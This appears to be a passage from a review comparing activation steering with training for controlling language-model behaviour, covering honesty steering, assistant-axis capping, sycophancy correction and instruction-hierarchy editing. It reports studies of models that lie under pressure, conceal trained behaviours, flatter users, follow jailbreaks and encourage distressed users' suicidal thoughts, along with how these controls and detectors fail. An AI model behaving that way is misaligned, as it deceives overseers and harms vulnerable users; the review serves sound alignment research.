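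Much of the improvement depended on steering the prompt as well as the reply. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens that Llama generated, honesty reached just 38 to 42, whichever method they used. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write. If so, a control that starts only after detecting a problem in the reply misses the best time to intervene.

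### Five turns of questions and ten turns of distress

The advantage of selective steering was clearer in the five-turn conversations about a concealed failure and the ten-turn conversations with a user in distress, both described earlier. All three methods restored the intended behaviour throughout.

Fixed steering produced the most repetition, and mirroring produced the least. Over the ten turns about compassion, only the replies under fixed steering lost coherence. The share of four-word sequences repeated within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18% by turn 9 under fixed steering, rose less under target projection, and stayed flat under mirroring.

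Under fixed steering, the replies' activations also stayed far beyond the normal range for honest or compassionate answers. With the selective methods, the activations moved closer to those of the well-prompted model as the conversation went on. We would expect this if good replies accumulate in the history and leave the control less to correct.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing tokens, because the fixed vector also shifted the activations much more overall. A weaker fixed vector, or one whose strength declined from turn to turn, might have repeated itself less. Herbster and colleagues also chose all the settings using single replies. If they had tuned the fixed vector on whole conversations, they might have picked a lower strength.

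### Does the honesty direction work elsewhere?

Herbster and colleagues then applied the same honesty direction to four situations it wasn't built for. MASK tests whether a model lies under pressure. In Among Us, a social deduction game, two impostors deceive the other players, called crewmates, and the researchers steered only the impostors. AuditBench gives an investigator agent a model trained to conceal a behaviour, and counts how often the agent discovers the behaviour. The last test used the Llama model described earlier, which had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice.

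| Test | No steering | Target projection | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK: honest answers | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us: games won by crewmates | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| AuditBench: hidden behaviours found | 42–44% | 83–91% | 83–91% |
| Fine-tuned model: misaligned answers | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |

The AuditBench ranges cover two groups of models, and the range for steering covers both methods. With AuditBench's original honesty-steering tool, the investigator had found only 35% to 39% of the hidden behaviours, fewer than without steering. In the fine-tuned model, steering fully restored honesty on MASK but only partly corrected the broader misalignment. The model gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning, but more than a fifth of its answers after fine-tuning were misaligned even with steering.

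These results are good evidence for the honesty direction, but they provide little evidence about adaptation. On MASK, fixed steering reached 77.1%, between the two selective methods. Herbster and colleagues left fixed steering out of the Among Us test to be sure that the impostors lost because of honesty, not poor play. They argue that the selective methods cause no measurable loss of ability, but target projection with the same honesty vector lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points. Worse play could therefore explain part of the 95%. The 80% with mirroring is more convincing, since mirroring lowered the MMLU score by only about 3 points.

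### Keeping a model in its assistant role

A model can drift even if nobody has given it an instruction to forget. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how chat models move away from their default character, the helpful assistant. They had three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations for each one. In all three models, the largest difference between characters was how much they resembled the assistant. Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as

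$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \bar h_{\text{characters}}$$

where the first term is the average activation when the model behaves normally and the second is the average over the characters it fully plays.

To measure drift, they average the activations in each reply and project the result onto this axis. For each of four subjects, they had other models act as users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

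The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. So a reply's position seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before, although the user's message also reflects the conversation so far. Drift also reversed in one conversation, where a jailbreak had made Qwen 3 32B play a dealer in illegal information. A series of ordinary how-to questions moved its replies back towards the assistant end of the axis, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

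Lu and colleagues asked models to play a character, then asked them something harmful. Replies further from the assistant end of the axis tended to be followed by more harmful ones ($r$ = 0.39 to 0.52 across the models). The character also mattered. A demon was more likely than an angel to give harmful answers, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

Their remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum for the projection:

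$$h' = h - \hat v\,\min(h\cdot\hat v - \tau,\ 0)$$

With a threshold $\tau$ of 1, projections of −2 and 0.9 both rise to 1, and a projection of 3 stays the same. Capping resembles steering to a target projection, except that it leaves tokens above the threshold unchanged. It had useful effects only when applied to several layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B).

The main test used 1,100 prompts that asked the model to play a character likely to help with something harmful. Without capping, 65% to 89% of replies to such prompts were harmful, depending on the model. Capping reduced the rate by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using results from the same kinds of test, so the reported reduction is probably somewhat optimistic.

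The evidence from longer conversations comes from a few case studies in which Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping. In one, a user came to believe they had discovered a new kind of mind in Qwen, and the model encouraged this belief even after the user mentioned their family's concern. The capped model was more cautious. In two others, models encouraged distressed users to withdraw from other people, and one eventually endorsed suicidal thoughts. With capping, the models suggested contact with others, and Llama's replies identified signs of serious distress. Replaying the same messages keeps the two versions comparable, but the user can't react to the new replies. A few selected conversations also can't show how often capping would help.

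### Changing the mix of traits at every turn

The methods above keep the same direction and change only where or how strongly they apply it. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, change the direction too. They build vectors for both ends of each "Big Five" personality trait. Before every reply, the model reads a description of its character and the current message, then assigns each trait a strength $\alpha_i$ between −2 and 2. The software ignores strengths of 0.5 or less in either direction and adds the rest together:

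$$v = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

In one example, the model plays a public defender whose colleague invites her to lunch just before a court deadline. The method sets the steering strength to 1 for dependable, −1 for outgoing and −0.5 for compassionate, and the model declines the invitation more firmly than it does without steering.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 800 scenarios, from 100 conversations of eight turns each. A judge model compared the steered and unsteered replies at every turn and preferred the steered one in 73% to 91% of cases, depending on the model. Steering therefore made the character more convincing, but showing that the vector must change from turn to turn would require a comparison with a fixed vector or a good prompt rather than with an unsteered model.

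Other results suggest that tracking the conversation adds little. Feng and colleagues also let the model choose the strengths from a longer stretch of the conversation:

| Text used to choose the strengths | Steered reply preferred |
|---|---|
| Current turn | 83.4% |
| Last 3 turns | 81.9% |
| Last 5 turns | 81.5% |
| All turns | 80.9% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that more history helps. Each turn presents a new situation and a new emotion, which favours relying on the current message. A test of slow drift might give a different result. On PersonalityBench, which uses single questions, the fixed vectors scored 9.60 with Llama-3-8B and fine-tuning scored 9.61, so adaptation had little room to improve the result.

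Steering worked better when the model could choose the strength more freely. When Feng and colleagues limited the choice to −1, 0 or 1, the preference rate fell from 83.4% to 75.2%. On general-knowledge questions, the model chose strengths close to zero, and its accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

### Correcting a model while it reasons

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives a control time to react. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MONICA*, use this to counter sycophancy. They train classifiers on examples of reasoning that either defers to a user's wrong suggestion or resists it. After every few sentences, the classifiers at several layers score the latest text from 0 to 1. If the highest score passes a threshold, the method sets a new strength from the average score $\bar S$:

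$$\alpha' = \alpha_{\min} + (\alpha_{\max}-\alpha_{\min})\,\bar S$$

If the strength can range from 2 to 10 and the average score is 0.8, the software sets the strength to 8.4 and then steers the following text away from sycophancy.

Hu and colleagues tested three models with up to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that came with a misleading hint. These are the averages when the hint was a user's suggestion, compared with an existing steering vector:

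| Test | Correct: steering vector | Correct: MONICA | Followed the hint: steering vector | Followed the hint: MONICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 32.8% | 43.8% | 8.3% | 13.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 34.7% | 35.5% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 39.7% | 42.7% | 36.8% | 34.2% |

MONICA produced more correct answers on all three tests, but it reduced sycophancy on only one. On AIME, the models followed the wrong suggestion more often with MONICA than with the existing vector. Much of the gain in correct answers must therefore come from avoiding other mistakes.

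Hu and colleagues also tested the value of adaptation more directly by removing the monitor and keeping the steering. The full method gave more correct answers for all four kinds of hint, but this comparison covered only one model and one set of questions. Every test was a single question, so none shows whether MONICA would help against a user who keeps objecting.

The correction also comes late. It affects only the text after a flawed step, so the step stays in the context and can still influence the answer. Eshraghi and colleagues describe an alternative that rewrites the flawed step itself, which takes extra computation each time.

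### Detectors make mistakes

An adaptive control depends on a detector that can be wrong. MONICA's better classifiers were right a little over 80% of the time on a validation set, but sycophantic passages may be much rarer in real use than they were there. If 10 passages in 100 are sycophantic and the detector classifies 80% of each kind correctly, it will flag 8 sycophantic passages and 18 harmless ones, so more than two-thirds of the corrections would be unnecessary.

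Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suggest skipping layers where their classifier is inaccurate. A classifier that can't tell the two kinds of text apart rates every token near 0.5, so every token at that layer gets about half of the full push and the control is effectively fixed.

Thresholds can also trigger steering on neutral text. On Llama, ordinary exam questions have projections near or below the honesty boundary, like the token at 0.9 in the example. Target projection moves such tokens all the way to the target, which explains its 16-point loss on MMLU. Mirroring moves them only slightly. On Qwen3.6-27B, target projection with the honesty vector didn't harm general ability, so a method that is safe on one model may not be safe on another.

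A threshold can also fail for users who write to the same model in another language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured the assistant axis of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the model's average activation during normal behaviour was below the English threshold for capping. An English cap would therefore alter ordinary replies in all of them, most of all in languages with little text on the web. These measurements don't show how much the replies would suffer.

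Even in English, the cap probably affects more than unusual replies. Lu and colleagues set the threshold at about the average projection of normal assistant replies. If those projections are spread evenly around the average, about half fall below the threshold, and the cap adjusts them slightly.

### Added computation and short tests

Adaptation needs little computation when the detector is a projection. Llama took 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering and between 60.6 and 61.3 with Herbster and colleagues' three methods, a difference within measurement noise. Feng and colleagues' method needs an extra prediction before each reply, which added 0.62 seconds to an average of 11.24 seconds. Setting up a control takes more work. Herbster and colleagues found the best layer for honesty about a third of the way through Llama and halfway through Qwen, so a developer has to repeat the search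 for each new model.

The larger gap is in testing. Few of these methods store anything from earlier in the text, and the tests of adaptive steering are short:

| Method | What it adapts | What it responds to | Longest test of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target projection and mirroring | Whether and how strongly | Current token | 10 turns |
| Activation capping | Whether and how strongly | Current token | Replayed case studies |
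| CLABS | Whether | Recent tokens in the reply | One reply |
| PERSONA | Strength and direction | Current message | 8 turns |
| MONICA | How strongly | Recent reasoning | One answer |

Adapting a control at every token does not guarantee that its effect will last. *DIAL* computes a separate change for each token, but its effect still weakened within ten turns, although training on longer conversations reduced the decline. Averages over a conversation can hide this fading. *Model vs. User* steered models towards some values while a simulated user pushed them towards opposing ones. Steering had a positive average effect on two of the three models, but the effect came mostly from the early turns and had faded well before the end.

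## When does training do better?

Training can build a behaviour into the weights, so the model needs no vector or mask and sometimes no prompt. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how strong the effect is, how long it lasts, what else it changes and how hard it is to revise. Few studies compare training with inference-time steering on the same model and test, and most of those use models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

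### How strong is the effect?

Training doesn't always produce the stronger effect. On AxBench, LoRA did better than most steering vectors but worse than a prompt, and in the *PERSONA* experiments vectors nearly matched fine-tuning on single questions (9.60 against 9.61). Yang and colleagues, in their comparison of 23 methods, included both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. These are the changes they measured on Gemma-2-2B, where concept, relevance and fluency are each scored from 0 to 2:

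| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Overall gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer steering | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

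Both kinds of training expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but their replies were less relevant to the request. The best steering method had a stronger effect than either. The figures for full fine-tuning are less certain because they cover only 13 concepts, compared with 50 for the other methods.

Companies also use training to teach models whose instructions take priority. If a system prompt says to answer in English and the user asks for French, the model should normally follow the system prompt. This ranking of sources is called the instruction hierarchy. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, enforce it without training, using a method called V-Steer that edits the key-value cache:

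1. The software runs the model on the prompt, stores the keys and values as usual, and notes which token the model is most likely to write first.
2. For each attention head, it calculates how much each of the two conflicting instructions adds to that token's logit.
3. In heads where the user's instruction adds more, it multiplies the cached values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25.
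4. The model writes its reply from the edited cache.

The direct contribution of a prompt token $t$ to the logit of the likely first token $y$, through one head, is

$$c_t = a_t\; r_y^{\top} W_O\, v_t$$

where $a_t$ is the token's share of attention, $v_t$ is its value, $W_O$ is the matrix that writes the head's output to the residual stream, and $r_y$ is the vector that turns the stream into the logit of $y$. Because $c_t$ is proportional to $v_t$, multiplying the value by 3.5 also multiplies the contribution by 3.5.

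Suppose the model is about to begin its reply with the French word "Je". In one head, the system instruction contributes −1 to this word's logit and the user's instruction contributes 3, for a total of 2. After the edit, they contribute −3.5 and 0.75, for a total of −2.75, so the head now makes a French reply less likely.

V-Steer makes this edit only once, so it barely slows the model down. Llama-3.1-8B took 10.4 milliseconds per token with V-Steer and 10.3 without it. A method that changed the attention weights at every step took 24.7 milliseconds.

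Zeng and colleagues tested V-Steer on IHEval, a benchmark of conflicts between system messages, user messages, conversation history and the output of tools. The prompt in this comparison states the hierarchy explicitly, and HieraCRO is a method that trains the model to follow it:

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 42.8 | 29.1 | 19.8 | 11.4 |
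| Prompt | 40.7 | 25.4 | 14.8 | 14.4 |
| V-Steer | 63.8 | 53.8 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| V-Steer and prompt | 65.6 | 54.2 | 33.0 | 47.6 |
| HieraCRO (trained) | 65.2 | 52.5 | 41.8 | 46.5 |

V-Steer alone did far better than the prompt and came close to training on the two larger models. With the prompt added, V-Steer scored higher than HieraCRO on three of the four models, but by less than two points each time. Training was clearly better on Qwen2.5-7B.

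Training also did better on safety tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best of three other trained models scored 85.5, compared with 39.1 for V-Steer and 54.2 for V-Steer with a prompt. V-Steer did better at following rules, scoring 70.8 compared with 64.9 for the best trained model.

V-Steer also needs labels showing which passages conflict. A simpler version treats the whole system message as one instruction and the whole user message as the other, but it scored only 46.6 on Qwen2.5-32B, less than four points above the score with no control. A trained model doesn't need these labels, which is an advantage in real conversations, where nobody marks the conflicting sentences in advance.

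### Does a trained behaviour last longer?

A behaviour trained into the weights doesn't depend on an instruction whose influence fades. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) tested how firmly models hold such behaviours. The researchers trained 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones, into three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B).

For each character, they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model answered a set of prompts with these statements in its instructions, and the smaller model answered the same prompts without them. They then trained the smaller model with preference optimisation to favour the larger model's answers. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself,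 and they trained it on these too.

The test used 500 new prompts with an added instruction such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only". A classifier then tried to identify the character from each reply. Models given a character by a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering preserved the character much better than prompting did on Llama and Gemma, but not on Qwen. The trained models' characters were the easiest to identify on average.

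This test favours training in one respect. A prompted model that drops its role when a user tells it to may just be following the latest instruction, which some developers would want. The test still shows that a user can remove a prompted character more easily than a trained one.

A second test checked whether the trained model stayed in character when the earlier reply wasn't. The original model wrote the first reply, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the second. The classifier's F1 score for the second reply was 0.95 on Llama and Gemma and 0.86 on Qwen. Without the training on reflections and self-conversations, the scores were between 0.66 and 0.84. One ordinary reply therefore seldom pulled the fully trained models out of character. Maiya and colleagues didn't run this test with prompting or steering, and they stopped at the second reply.

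Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested much longer conversations in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to play a therapy patient, a student or a casual conversation partner. Researchers use such simulated people to train and test other chatbots, but a simulated patient with depression may seem cured after a few kind words from the therapist.

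A judge model, Llama-3.1-70B, decides whether each line $r_t$ fits the persona description $P$. The consistency score is the share of lines that do:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

where $J$ is 1 if the line fits and 0 if it doesn't. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model holds whole conversations, receives a reward for each line, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring lines more likely. They compared PPO with ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations, and with KTO, which learns from existing lines labelled good or bad.

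The persona description stayed in the prompt for every method. These are the scores for the patient, where the number of lines includes both speakers:

| Lines in the conversation | Prompt only | Fine-tuning | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| 60 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.88 |

PPO made the patient far more consistent, while fine-tuning and KTO made it less consistent than the prompt alone, so changing the weights doesn't guarantee a stable persona. Fine-tuning and KTO train the model on existing conversations, whereas PPO also trains it on conversations shaped by its own earlier lines.

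Larger models didn't solve the problem either. With a prompt alone, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.64 as the patient and Qwen3-32B scored 0.46, while the much smaller model averaged 0.90 after PPO. The benefit of PPO depended on the role, though. As a casual conversation partner, the smaller model did about as well with ordinary fine-tuning as with PPO, averaging 0.98 with both.

Abdulhai and colleagues write that consistency after PPO stays stable or improves as conversations get longer. It stayed near 0.99 for the student but fell from 0.95 to 0.88 for the patient. Each score is also an average over a whole conversation, so the last lines may be less consistent than the average.

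The scores for the trained models come from only about ten conversations at each length. The judge that gave those scores also supplied the training reward, so the model may have learned to score well with that particular judge, though human ratings supported the improvement. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can also penalise changes that make sense, such as a patient gradually feeling better.

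Other trained behaviours have also proved unstable. Lu and colleagues saw models drift from their trained assistant character. Yao and colleagues found that models capitulated more after post-training than before. The LoRA in *DIAL* lost its concept from the second turn, even after training on longer conversations.

### What else does training change?

Maiya and colleagues asked a judge model which of two replies was more coherent, given the character the model was meant to have. These are the shares of comparisons that the trained model won:

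| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Steering vector | 78% | 94% | 82% |

The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the answers used for training, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own. The steering strengths were set by hand, and a more careful search might have made the steered replies more coherent.

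They report that training hardly affected general ability, except for the malicious character, whose description includes an instruction to mislead people. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 48% with both of the well-meaning characters they tested, far more than the standard error of 1.2 points. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, rose by more than ten points. Abdulhai and colleagues found almost no change in general instruction-following after PPO, with a win rate of 22.5% on AlpacaEval compared with 22.9% before.

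V-Steer also has side effects. The simpler version, which weakens the whole user message, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 66.1% to 57.6%. With a milder setting, the score was 64.2%, and the model still followed the system instruction in 61% of conflicts, compared with 7% without steering. When the system and user instructions agreed, V-Steer lowered the average IHEval score by two points and the score on one of the safety tasks by nearly nine.

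Training can also teach a model an unwanted trait along with the intended skill. If some of the example answers flatter the user, the model may learn to flatter. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers addressed this by letting the model learn a trait such as sycophancy, then subtracting the trait's persona vector while the model ran. Subtracting it reduced the trait but also lowered general ability, and Maiya and colleagues note that the loss grows with steering strength.

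The researchers then tried adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards, which they call preventative steering. During training, the vector pushes the model towards the trait the developer wants to avoid. Fine-tuning changes the weights only as far as necessary to fit the examples. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model doesn't need to learn the trait if the vector already supplies it.

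A toy example shows the effect. Suppose that fitting the training data requires a total shift of 2 towards flattery. Let $w$ be the shift that the weights learn and $s$ the shift that the vector supplies. Training reduces the error

$$L(w) = (w+s-2)^2$$

until $w = 2-s$. Without steering, the weights learn a shift of 2. With $s = 2$, the error is zero from the start and the weights learn nothing. When the developer removes the vector, the flattery goes with it. With $s = 3$, the weights learn a shift of −1, so the finished model flatters less than it did before training.

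Real networks can also learn a trait through other directions and layers, which one vector doesn't cover. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on answers that showed sycophancy or hallucination (making things up). Without steering, the finished models showed the trait in 89% to 100% of cases. These are the results with the strongest preventative steering, along with the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a safety benchmark:

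| Model | Sycophancy remaining | Hallucination remaining | Harmful requests: hallucination data, no steering | Harmful requests: hallucination data, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 70% | 91% | 6% |

Preventative steering preserved general ability, as its developers had found, but it removed only part of either trait. Its largest effect was on the refusal of harmful requests, which nobody had targeted. Much of this effect may come from undoing damage to refusal caused by the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned on the hallucination data complied with far more harmful requests than models fine-tuned on the sycophancy data (61% versus 8% on Llama), so training on made-up facts seems to have weakened refusal as well.

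The effect on safety wasn't always good. With the sycophancy vector, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, though results on a different safety test improved slightly. Each result comes from a single training run.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues also subtracted the vectors from the original models at inference time, and the traits then appeared in less than 6% of cases. Those models had not been fine-tuned on the bad answers and showed the traits in only 4% to 34% of cases before steering, so this result doesn't show that inference-time steering works better.

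A trait can also remain hidden after training. Inoculation prompting works like preventative steering, but with an instruction instead of a vector. The developer includes a request for the bad behaviour in the training prompts, then leaves it out after training. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Adapters* that prompts resembling the instruction can bring the behaviour back, even if they tell the model not to do it.

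Their alternative is to train a small LoRA on the bad trait alone, then freeze it and attach it while a second LoRA learns the task. The developer then discards the first LoRA. The basic version left fewer and weaker triggers and strongly suppressed bad traits, but on average over nine experiments it kept less of the desired behaviour than preventative steering did. These averages are very uncertain.

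### What does it cost to change course?

A developer who wants different behaviour can rewrite a prompt in minutes, but training usually requires new data for each behaviour. Maiya and colleagues, for example, used about 14 million tokens of training text for each combination of model and character, and revised the character descriptions after testing early versions.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that generating and scoring 1,200 conversations took two to three days on two high-end graphics processors for each role. PPO then took about ten hours on three to five processors, while ordinary fine-tuning took half an hour on two. If the developer later decides that the patient should recover gradually, they have to change the reward and run the training again.

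Steering vectors usually need less data than training does. Yang and colleagues found that difference-of-means vectors kept a fairly large share of their effect with only a few examples, while LoRA needed more examples to come close to its full effect. But the vectors' full effect was much weaker than LoRA's.

Steering also requires tuning for each model, which training partly avoids. Maiya and colleagues needed steering strengths of 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma to get similar behaviour, but could use the same training procedure on all three.

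A developer can undo training by reloading the old weights, but adjusting a trained behaviour is harder. With V-Steer, a developer can trade some obedience to the system prompt for general ability by changing one number before the next reply.

### Which combinations work?

The best evidence for long conversations supports combining training with a prompt. Abdulhai and colleagues kept the persona in the prompt after PPO training, so their results show what training adds to a prompt, but not how well it works alone. The prompt also lets one trained model play many patients.

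Adding a prompt to V-Steer raised its IHEval score on three of four models, by more than nine points on Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it by four points on Qwen2.5-7B. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that adding a weak role vector to a prompt also improved single answers, although on Qwen the extra effect had disappeared by turn 30. Developers therefore have to test each combination on the model they plan to use and over conversations of realistic length.

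Steering can also support training, either by limiting what a model learns from flawed data or by correcting the model afterwards. Herbster and colleagues applied the honesty vector to the Llama model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, but it only partly corrected the model. Such a vector could therefore reduce the harm until a developer retrained the model, but it couldn't replace retraining.
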